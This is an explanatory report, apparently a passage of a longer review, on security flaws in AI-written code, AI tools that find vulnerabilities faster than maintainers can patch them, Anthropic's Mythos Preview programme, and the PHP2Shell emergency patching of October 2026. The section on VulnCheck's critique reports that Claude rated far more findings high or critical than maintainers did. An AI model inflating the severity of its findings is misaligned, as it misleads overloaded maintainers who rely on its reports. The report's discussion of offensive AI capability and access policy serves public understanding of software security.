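He et al. found no rise in the share of pull requests that undid, or reverted, an earlier change. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But programmers usually revert a change because it breaks something they can see, and a vulnerability often breaks nothing until somebody attacks it. The flaw in Log4j went unnoticed through eight years of ordinary use. Maintainers are also more likely to patch an old vulnerability than to revert the change that introduced it, because later code depends on that change.

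A short test would also catch very little. Ozment and Schechter measured that finding half of OpenBSD's original flaws took at least 2.6 years. At that pace, only about 6% would be found within 90 days. Suppose AI doubled the share of changes that contain a vulnerability from 1% to 2%, and maintainers reverted every flawed change they found. The revert rate after 90 days would rise by about 0.06 percentage points, which is too little for a study of this kind to detect.

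Weaker review might even lower the revert rate, because fewer people would read the code closely enough to notice a mistake. The rate can also fall while the number of reverts grows. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, but total pull requests rose faster.

### Agents and people in the same projects

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) directly compares 33,596 pull requests from five commercial agents with 4,027 from people. The agents opened theirs under their own names, which is how the public dataset AIDev identifies them. The human pull requests came from projects that also received agents' work, all between December 2024 and July 2025.

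Within 90 days, maintainers reverted 11.5% of the changes they had accepted from people, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin, an agent made by Cognition. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate.

Kraishan also searched the new code for "security smells", patterns that often accompany a vulnerability, such as a password written into the program. These smells appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's. Codex wrote about 59% of the agents' pull requests in this check, so the agents' lower rate mostly reflects one product. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but longer changes have more room for mistakes, and its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's.

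People decide which tasks to give an agent and may keep the difficult ones for themselves, which would make the agents look better. Some of the "human" pull requests probably contain AI-written code that a programmer submitted under their own name, which would make the comparison less clear. The agents of mid-2025 were also much weaker than today's.

Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, used the same dataset and found a security smell in 38.9% of 4,022 agent pull requests, 13 times Kraishan's rate. They examined high-impact files. They had an AI model judge the code and checked its judgements by hand, whereas Kraishan matched fixed patterns. They also counted weaknesses in how a project obtains its outside components, which made up 82.3% of the smells they found and which Kraishan did not look for.

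In pull requests that AI agents opened, nearly all the most serious smells that Sakib and colleagues found were passwords or keys written into the code. People working alongside the agents had introduced 67.6% of the genuine ones. Human and automated reviewers missed 81.1% before the code was merged.

Two other studies relied on programmers who credited an AI tool in writing. For *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and collected 19,816 files. They read a sample of 100 files that their rules had accepted and found that 88 involved AI. They then compared the AI-written parts with code of similar length and in the same language, from the same project before its first known use of AI. The differences were small across more than 50 measures, and whether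 the AI-written code had more security problems depended on the programming language.

Schreiber and Tippe analysed 7,703 files that programmers had attributed to AI tools. Surikov (2026) reports in *Securing AI-Generated Code* that a scanner found at least one weakness in 12.1% of the files, and that Python files did worst. Without a matching figure for human-written files, it is unclear whether 12.1% is high or low.

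| Study | AI-written code examined | How the researchers identified it | Result for AI | Result for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 33,596 pull requests | Agent's own name on the pull request | 2.9% with a security smell | 4.6% |
| Sakib and colleagues | 4,022 pull requests | Same dataset as Kraishan | 38.9% with a security smell | Not measured |
| Mao and colleagues | 19,816 files | Comments crediting an AI tool | Small differences from human code | Matched code from the same projects |
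| Schreiber and Tippe | 7,703 files | Attribution to an AI tool | 12.1% with a detectable weakness | Not measured |

Programmers who label AI-written code may be more careful than those who don't, which would make AI-written code look better in the last two studies than it really is. Scanning a finished file can make it look worse, because the scan can also count flaws that were there before the AI's change. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) addresses this by scanning each file just before and just after an AI-authored change and counting only new problems on the changed lines.

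The two studies with a human comparison did not find AI-written code in real projects to be several times worse than human code. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code, a figure that *VibeGuard* repeats, but those issues include much besides security. None of these studies tried to exploit the flaws it counted, so none measured how many real vulnerabilities the AI-written and human code contained.

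### Tracing public vulnerabilities to AI tools

Since May 2025, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology has run Vibe Security Radar, a tracker that searches for reported software flaws introduced by AI tools. For each entry in public databases such as the CVE catalogue, it looks for the change that fixed the flaw, then uses the project's history to find the earlier change that introduced the faulty lines. If that earlier change bears an AI tool's signature, such as a line naming the tool as co-author or a bot's e-mail address, an AI model examines whether the change caused the flaw.

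The laboratory found about 18 such cases in 2025. In 2026 it found 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in the first 20 days of March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. That brought the total to 74, of which Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* rates 14 as critical and 25 as high. On March 24, the laboratory's dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, listed 78 cases, 43 of them critical or high.

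Some of the rise reflects which tools people use. Claude Code, which accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March, always leaves a signature, while Copilot's suggestions leave no trace. As programmers moved from suggestions to agents, the tracker could detect more AI-written flaws. One project also raised the count considerably. Half of the ten most recent cases on the dashboard were in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that security researchers were examining closely at the time.

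An AI agent's signature on a commit is weak proof that the agent wrote the code. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for AI agents' involvement in fixing vulnerabilities, points out that programmers can write whatever they like in commit records and that an agent's name may also be a person's. Claude and Devin, for example, are both first names. A co-author line also doesn't show which lines of code the agent wrote.

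Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, told Infosecurity Magazine that the real number was probably five to ten times higher, or 400 to 700 cases. Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, which had more than 300 published flaws. Its developers relied heavily on AI but had removed most of the signatures, so the laboratory could confirm AI as the cause of only about 20. If AI caused all 300, the tracker missed about 14 in every 15. But the laboratory picked OpenClaw because so many signatures were missing, and the tracker should miss a smaller share in projects that keep them. It could miss a larger share in projects whose programmers use only unsigned suggestions. Nobody has measured how common each kind of project is.

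Zhao also argued in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that AI had likely caused more than 74 of about 50,000 published vulnerabilities. Claude Code alone made more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, so if AI had caused only 74, its code would have to be vastly safer than human code, which Zhao did not find credible.

That comparison exaggerates the puzzle. Only 24% of the 46,831 entries on the dashboard, or about 11,200, had a fix that the laboratory could trace, so the 78 cases are about 0.7% of the entries it could check. Most newly reported flaws are also old. Robinson and colleagues found an average of almost five years between the first flawed version of an npm package and the fixed one, and coding agents did not exist five years ago. The share of AI-written flaws should therefore be low in early 2026 even if agents wrote flaws as often as people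 do. The 74 cases are a sound minimum, but there is no good basis yet for the multiplier.

### Applications that AI built from scratch

Most of the code in these studies went into projects that experienced programmers maintain. Vibe-coded applications, whose owners may never read the code, seem to be much less secure. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and of Lovable, a service that builds websites from a description. They kept only projects in which AI had made the first commit and accounted for at least 90% of both the commits and the lines. This left 9,041 applications, including 984 publicly accessible websites.

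They audited 200 of those websites, chosen at random. Four combinations of AI agent and security instructions produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. They removed duplicates and had another agent test the rest. Two researchers then read the code for each remaining report and kept the report only if both thought an attacker could exploit the flaw. This left 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the websites had at least one. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities were rated high or critical.

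About 63% of the flaws arose because neither the agent nor the user recognised that a security rule applied. In other cases the agent knew about the rule but put off applying it. One application's log-in code contained a note to add a password check, and the owner put the site online without the check.

An earlier version of the study, which has circulated more widely, covered 10,517 applications and 1,471 vulnerabilities, according to Daniel Vaughan's blog post *The Insecurity of Vibe-Coded Applications*. That version required AI to have written only 85% of a project. Between the earlier version and the later one, the share of websites with a flaw barely changed, from 90% to 91%, but the number of high and critical flaws fell by nearly a third, from about 1,130 to 780. The share is therefore more dependable than the number of serious flaws. Neither version includes websites that people wrote,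 and small sites that amateurs build by hand might do badly too.

Few of these flaws lead to a known loss. Resilient Cyber cites a Wired count of nearly 380,000 vibe-coded applications open to the public. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, were leaking sensitive medical, financial or company data. That share is far below 91%, partly because many of these applications hold nothing worth stealing.

The best-documented cases are small. In 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for a competitor of Lovable, scanned 1,645 applications built with the service and found that 170 let strangers read their users' data because their databases lacked proper rules about who could see which records. The CVE entry for the problem has a severity score of 9.3. In February 2026 the security company Wiz reported that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had left its database open, exposing about 35,000 e-mail addresses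 and 1.5 million access tokens. Moltbook's founder had said that AI wrote all of the site's code.

The same month, Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, took on about $1.8 million in bad debts because a new price formula omitted one multiplication and valued a token worth about $2,200 at little more than a dollar. Claude was listed as a co-author of the change, though people had approved it.

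People also blame AI for failures it may not have caused. When hackers took about 72,000 images from Tea, a dating-safety app, in July 2025, many commentators assumed AI had written the app. The company said the images came from an old storage system for people who had joined before February 2024, when hardly anyone used AI to build whole applications. Press reports have linked AI coding to outages at Amazon, and *Vibe Coding* cites an article in which Amazon denied the link.

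These incidents were all much smaller than the earlier mass breaches. The MOVEit and Equifax breaches each affected thousands of times as many people as there were e-mail addresses in Moltbook's open database. Each vibe-coded application has its own users and database, so breaking into one does not give access to the others.

Zhao warns that AI models tend to repeat the same errors, so an attacker who finds one can search for it in thousands of projects, much as Palmer found the same weakness in 170. The maintainer of a shared component can publish one patch for every firm that uses it, but when a model has written the same flaw into thousands of separate programs, each owner has to find and repair it alone, and many vibe coders would not know how.

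A flaw on the scale of Heartbleed would have to be in a component that many organisations share. The tracker lists one flaw in a component of this kind, wolfSSL, an encryption library that manufacturers build into small devices. The flaw is in a change that Devin helped to write. It is rated medium severity, and exploiting it requires physical access to the device. But all five of the flaws behind the mass breaches were at least about two years old when the software's makers patched them, and agents have been writing large amounts of shared code only since 2025, so serious flaws in that code may not have been found yet.

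## AI systems that find flaws faster than people fix them

AI models can also search for flaws in code written by people and other models. In early October 2024 an AI agent called Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite, a free database program used in phones, browsers and many other products. Google Project Zero (2024), which built the agent with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, described the error as Big Sleep's first find in real software. SQLite's developers fixed the error the day they heard about it, before it reached an official release. Two years later, Anthropic alone had a list of almost 38,000 suspected flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had patched 629 of them.

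### Early finds and a contest

In July 2025 The Hacker News reported that Big Sleep had found a second SQLite flaw, with a severity score of 7.2, before attackers could use it. Google's analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to exploit a flaw in SQLite, and they used Big Sleep to identify it.

The next month, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in open-source programs with a total of 54 million lines of code. Together, the seven finalists' systems found 54 (77%) and correctly patched 43 (61%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. In the final, they also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and offered patches for 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task. A patch earned up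 to three times as many points as a find. Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, scored 393 points and won the $4 million first prize. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori scored 219 and 211.

The finalists patched four in five of the planted flaws they found. A patch counted in the contest if it passed the organisers' tests, but in a real project a maintainer has to understand the flaw, accept the patch, check that it breaks nothing else and release it.

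### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Instead, it gave access to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* described this as a "head start" for defenders.

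Anthropic publicised old flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg about five million times without detecting the mistake. Later in April, VulnCheck, a security company that tracks vulnerabilities, could tie only one CVE entry directly to Glasswing. The entry was for a remote code execution flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Mythos Preview had found and exploited the flaw without human help.

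A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD is consistent with the evidence that its old code gets safer. At the pace Ozment and Schechter measured, two or three of the roughly 130 original flaws would remain after 27 years. Mythos Preview seems to be good at finding the last few flaws that people miss.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported that about 50 partners using the Claude model Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In the wolfSSL encryption library, Mythos Preview found a flaw that would have let an attacker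 run a convincing copy of a bank's website. By October the number of verified flaws had reached at least 129,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Outsiders cannot check most of these, because companies usually repair their own products without publishing every flaw.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Outsiders can see more of Anthropic's own search of open-source software, because the company publishes running totals. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November, which include flaws found by its other models:

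| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates, before anyone checks them | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 31% of those confirmed |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | |
| Maintainer replied | 3,635 | 71% of reports |
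| Patched | 629 | 12% of reports |

Most candidates have not got past the first stage. Six outside firms reproduce each finding, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer, which takes skilled people a lot of time. Anthropic calls this the "rate limiting step". The firms prioritize the findings that look most serious, so the 94% does not show how many of the other 31,590 candidates are real.

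Anthropic has reported fewer than a third of the flaws that the firms confirmed. Some of the others don't need to be reported. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed total includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because no attacker could reach the faulty code. But many genuine flaws remain unreported because Anthropic and the firms have too few people to report them.

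Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports without outside review, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. In October it had put this number at nearly 5,000, but it then found that many reports duplicated its other findings and stopped counting them. Some maintainers had therefore probably received more than one report of the same bug.

The last step, from report to patch, is also slow. In May Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to the 90 days that its policy normally allows before it publishes a flaw. That explains less now, because the 90 days had passed by the end of August for all 1,596 flaws it had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, only about 40% of those flaws would be fixed. Anthropic also said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average necessarily leaves out flaws that are still unpatched.

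Fixes probably lag mainly because maintainers are short of time. Several told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Companies that pay people to repair their own code have been much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning service for businesses, customers used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of Anthropic's findings by then.

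Anthropic's totals also stop at the point where the maintainer releases a patch, before users have installed it.

### An independent count

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has kept a separate count since April, using CVE records, the Linux project's history and Anthropic's own lists. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of them. Garrity sees this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But exploitation would also be low if defenders found the flaws first and patched them, so the count of two is weak evidence of what attackers could do with such a model.

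Garrity's harshest criticism is that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and November but only 15 fixes, bringing total fixes to 217. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these figures against Anthropic's and found that 217 is the number of findings marked "fixed" in its public ledger of individual findings. Anthropic's wider count of patches rose from 421, when Garrity wrote about it in September, to 629, so maintainers had released about 200 patches in the period, not 15. This is still very few compared with 12,000 new findings.

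Garrity also objects to the 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, taking them as proof that other people find flaws while Anthropic holds them back. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a bug it had already listed under another entry, so most of them show careless bookkeeping rather than rediscovery. It counts findings that match publicly known issues among the 419 "withdrawn" entries, which also include findings withdrawn for other reasons.

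The criticism that Claude overrates severity is stronger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The outside firms' ratings were much closer to Claude's and matched them in 88% of cases. Maintainers know best how people use their software and whether an attacker could reach the flaw, so their ratings are probably the better guide to what to repair first. Inflated ratings harm overloaded maintainers, who have to read every report if they cannot trust the label "critical".

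The outside review seems to matter a great deal. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program that transfers data on billions of devices. In November he described 45 reports curl had received from Anthropic. Of the 34 published by then, VulnCheck counted 19 that were not vulnerabilities, six that were real but of low severity, and nine that still needed a decision. So about a quarter of the 25 reports curl had assessed were vulnerabilities, compared with 94% of the findings that the outside firms reviewed. VulnCheck links these reports to OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. But curl is also one of the most thoroughly examined open-source programs, so it should have fewer real flaws left to find.

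VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning project, so both have something to gain from the comparison. Cornelißen's project checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 software projects. The checking probably helps, but the project also reported an average of only eight flaws per software project, and maintainers can deal with eight reports far more easily than with hundreds.

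### Bounties and maintainers

Stenberg was having trouble with AI-written reports before Mythos Preview. Starting in 2019, curl paid for reports through HackerOne, awarding more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. More than 15% of reports used to describe real flaws, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Many reports came from people who had asked a chatbot to find a flaw and left curl's volunteers to check its answer. Stenberg ended the payments at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit such reports.

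AI tools could already produce good reports when a skilled person checked the results. In autumn 2025 a researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent the curl project a long list of possible bugs from several AI tools, and its developers made about 50 fixes as a result.

Bug reports generally improved in 2026, but better reports can mean more work. Suppose a maintainer needs one hour to check a report and ten hours to repair a real flaw. If 5 of 100 reports are real, the maintainer spends 100 hours checking and 50 repairing, or 150 in total. If 90 are real, repairs take 900 hours and the total rises to 1,000. The software ends up much safer, but only if someone has the extra 850 hours to do the work.

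In March 2026, HackerOne stopped accepting new reports to the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had long paid for flaws found in open-source software, because people were finding flaws faster than the projects could repair them. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, relied on the fund and stopped paying bounties too. The curl project kept receiving reports after it ended payments. Since 26 October it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, which saves its volunteers from handling each one in confidence but lets attackers read the reports before a patch exists.

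Security reports to the Linux kernel's maintainers have risen from two or three a week two years ago to between five and ten a day (TechSpot, 2026). Most documented kernel flaws are minor or affect obsolete equipment, and earlier in the year the maintainers deleted a batch of old drivers that contained dozens of them. Deleting unused code is an easy repair that would have saved Knight Capital.

In May Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, complained that AI reports had made its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Many people were running the same tools and reporting the same bugs. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes his advice to them to read the documentation and write a patch as well. He has also called the surge in reports "short-term pain" with a long-term benefit, because each bug found and fixed is gone. But according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How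 AI is Impacting the Hunt*, he thought it could burn out small teams, especially when the sender of a report never answers questions about it.

By November Torvalds was more optimistic. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists a 9 November report that he saw signs the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that AI-written fixes had outnumbered bug reports in BPF, the part of the kernel that lets users load small programs into it. If the same happened in other projects, it would ease the shortage of people to write fixes.

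Someone still has to review those repairs. At about the same time, a reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code stepped down, blaming the time wasted on poor AI-written patches. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes the reviewer as saying "we're only at the start of this". Both views are impressions from people who see different parts of the project. Linux also has many paid developers, so a peak there would not mean that small volunteer projects had passed theirs.

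### The flaws still waiting

In June, Garrity calculated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidates at the pace of its first 60 days. The same calculation for the period from May to November gives more than four years. This estimate is crude because many candidates will turn out to be false or duplicates, but the queue is getting longer. Anthropic's models are also still improving. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that in November the company released Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding vulnerabilities.

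Other people may find the same flaws in the meantime. By September, Garrity had found 18 cases in which maintainers patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. In one case, the security company AISLE had discovered a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Torvalds warned that if one person finds a bug with AI, somebody else has probably found it too.

If that is right, it weakens Rescorla's argument against looking for flaws, which depends on rediscovery being rare. When many people point similar models at the same code, the rediscovery rate is likely to be higher than the 22% or less that Herr and colleagues found in 2017, though nobody has shown that it is high enough to refute the argument.

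Faster rediscovery is also a reason to shorten disclosure deadlines. From January 2027 Anthropic plans to allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A company with paid staff may be able to meet that deadline, but a volunteer with a queue of reports may not, and publication would then reveal an unpatched flaw to attackers.

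A long list of unpatched flaws is also a target for theft, as the NSA's hacking tools were, although most of Anthropic's findings are unchecked candidates rather than working exploits.

### Who should have access

Anthropic expects many companies to have models like Mythos Preview soon, and wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. On this view, releasing the model to everyone would help attackers immediately, while defenders would need weeks or months to write, test and install patches. Giving the model first to organisations whose software billions of people use lets them fix the most important flaws before attackers have the same ability. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* makes a similar argument for open-source maintainers, who would otherwise face many AI-generated zero-days without comparable tools.

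The objection is that most defenders are outside the programme, and that a private company decides who counts as a defender. A small company that makes software for hospitals, or for its own use, cannot use the model to check its code. If attackers get a comparable model from another developer, such companies are exposed and have had no head start. Once the chosen firms publish patches, companies that are slow to install them are also at risk.

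How much the restriction achieves depends on what public models can do. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, but said they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at exploiting what they found. So the restriction did little to stop attackers from finding ordinary flaws, and was more useful for limiting their ability to build difficult exploits. This is a good reason to share the model's findings more widely than the model itself.

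Anthropic has moved in that direction. In June it announced access for about 150 more organisations. In August it began scanning business customers' code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that these customers receive the results but cannot use the model directly. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for vetted security teams. A small firm can now get some of the benefit if it can afford the service and has someone to act on the results.

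Open-source projects often have nobody to review repairs. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it committed up to $100 million in usage credits but only $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source security. Credits can pay for AI models to search for more flaws and draft repairs, but not for a maintainer to review them.

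## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and the strain of emergency patching

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, including every site built with WordPress. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released patches for two critical vulnerabilities, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run programs on a web server without a password. PHP's developers had noticed the weakness behind one of the flaws two years earlier.

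### A weakness left unfixed since 2024

In 2024 the security company Quarkslab spent two months on the first outside audit of PHP in years. A tight budget restricted the audit to part of the code, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a PHP developer found another problem. PHP limits how much memory each request to a website may use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid.

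The developers suspected that an attacker could exploit this, but nobody found a way, and other flaws had clearer effects. They still drafted several repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs, making it easier to knock a site offline, or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The security team decided by consensus and feared making the wrong choice, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, gives this history in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). It calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the team's way of making decisions and its lack of resources. The team has since started deciding by majority.

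The security firm Calif began another audit on 30 July 2026, as part of an OpenAI programme for open-source projects. Twelve days later, Calif researcher Ryan Austin reported a working attack based on the memory problem. OpenAI reported the same problem that day, and the Google-owned security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August. In the second, related vulnerability, PHP could keep using an earlier request's memory after a fatal error.

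A person found the original weakness in 2024, and AI later helped researchers work out how to exploit it. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports Wiz's claim that one researcher with AI did in a week what would once have taken a top team months. That claim fits the timeline, since two years passed without an exploit and then two reports came in one day. But the timeline somewhat exaggerates AI's advantage, because PHP's few developers had not spent those two years trying to build an attack.

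### Why "nobody can exploit it" goes out of date

A small team with too many reports has to fix the dangerous flaws first, and in 2024 it was reasonable to give a theoretical flaw lower priority. But whether anyone can exploit a flaw depends on the skills and tools available at the time. Suppose a project has put aside ten such flaws, and each year there is a 2% chance that somebody finds a way to exploit any given one. The chance that at least one becomes dangerous within a year is 18%. If better AI raises the 2% to 20%, that chance rises to 89%, although the code has not changed.

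Two days after the October release, PHP's developers faced a similar decision about a third flaw. Exploiting it required "a very unlikely combination" of settings, so they left the fix for a routine release (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). This time they announced the flaw immediately and told users which setting to switch off. On 19 November, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that a patch was on its way. This looks like a better way to handle a flaw of uncertain severity than keeping it on a private list with no deadline. It works only if users can protect themselves before a patch exists, because the announcement also tells attackers where to look.

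### A secret shared by a hundred organisations

PHP's developers publish source code, but most people install PHP from a Linux distributor, a hosting company or a ready-made package. Each supplier had to prepare its own version of the patch, so nearly 100 organisations joined an embargo, agreeing to keep the flaws secret until a set day. Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation described the preparations in an interview for Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. Cloudflare and similar companies wrote rules to block attacks on websites that had not yet installed the patch. The developers also had to find every place in the code where the mistake occurred, because missing one would have required another emergency release.

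They planned to publish on 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report. That met the usual 90-day deadline but not the 30-day one that Anthropic plans to set for serious flaws. A 30-day deadline would have expired on 10 September, eight days before OpenAI reported more ways to exploit the memory problem, so a patch finished by then might have been incomplete. PHP also had people working on this full time, and many open-source projects do not.

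Waiting was a risk too, because other people were finding the same flaw. On 16 October one of the researchers told Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard says it found the problem itself that night by giving an AI model a basic prompt to look for serious flaws. The tip had told Chainguard where to search, so this was not an independent discovery, but it suggests that by then a hint was nearly as useful as the full details.

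The next day, four days before the patches came out, Amazon recorded someone trying to exploit the flaws, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attackers had either obtained the details from someone inside the embargo or worked them out independently.

The flaws' existence became public at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, when their CVE numbers began circulating online. The posts gave a severity score of 10.0, but the real score was 9.2. Because the posts contained no technical details and distributors were still preparing their packages, the developers moved the release forward by only one day. About five hours later, Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack working against real targets. It deleted the video, but copies spread (Constantin (2026), *A structural failure*).

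A leak was fairly likely with so many participants. If each of 100 organisations has a 1% chance of leaking, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Including more organisations protects more users on the day of release, but it also makes an earlier leak more likely.

At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the agreed release, Chainguard published patched versions of PHP for anyone to use. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, cited how easy the flaw was to find, the leak, and reports from other security companies that attackers were already exploiting it. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that those companies had seen only attempts to exploit it. The two also disagree about whether Chainguard warned the others. Barnes (2026) sides with Adermann in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, arguing that somebody is always probing,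 so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

Lorenc was right that attackers were active, as Amazon's record from 17 October shows. But Chainguard's early release gave attackers a patch to study while most users still had none. If any one of 100 organisations may end an embargo on its own judgement, the most worried one will decide for all. Chainguard's decision seems to have done little harm, because attackers found the flaws hard to exploit.

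### Millions of attempts and about thirty break-ins

Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by the next morning. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful attempts. On 24 October, Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity, who runs decoy servers to attract attackers, gave the first detailed public evidence that an attempt had succeeded. Two days later, CISA added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to patch.

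| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Attempts on its network by 22 October | Millions |
| Check Point, a security company | Organisations "affected", a term it left undefined | 10% worldwide |
| Karimi | Attackers' commands that ran on decoy servers | 35 |
| GreyNoise, which monitors internet attacks | Successful exploitations by 29 October | At least 6 |
| Dream, a security company | Firewalls broken into, mostly on 23 and 24 October | 24 |

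Only the last two rows come close to counting break-ins. They add up to about 30, which may be too high because some of GreyNoise's six could be decoys too. Dream attributes its 24 cases to a Chinese group. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes how the attackers narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets. On 22 of the 24, they only left themselves a way back in. They went further on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the US government. CISA declined to comment on Dream's report.

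The total could also be too low, because attackers could use the flaws to read passwords from a server's memory without running their own program, which is harder to detect. The counts also stop eight days after the patch, and the intruders at Equifax went unnoticed for far longer. Still, nothing like the mass theft through MOVEit seems to have happened here.

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concludes that a wave of mass hacks was "largely averted" because the embargo mostly held and the defenders were lucky. The vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster. Most attackers had to adapt their method to each type of server, and several of the exploits shown on social media worked only on specially altered machines. The embargo, the blocking rules and the difficulty of the attack all helped, but we can't tell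 from one case how much each contributed. The same leak might have led to a much worse outcome if the flaw had been easier to exploit.

Many organisations also had trouble finding out whether they were at risk, as they had with Log4j. PHP can be part of a purchased product, such as the firewalls in Dream's report, and the owners might not realise they use it. At least one of the flaws affects versions as old as PHP 5.4, released in 2012. The project no longer maintains version 8.1 or anything older, but it made an exception and published basic fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. Owners of earlier versions depend on a distributor or a paid support company.

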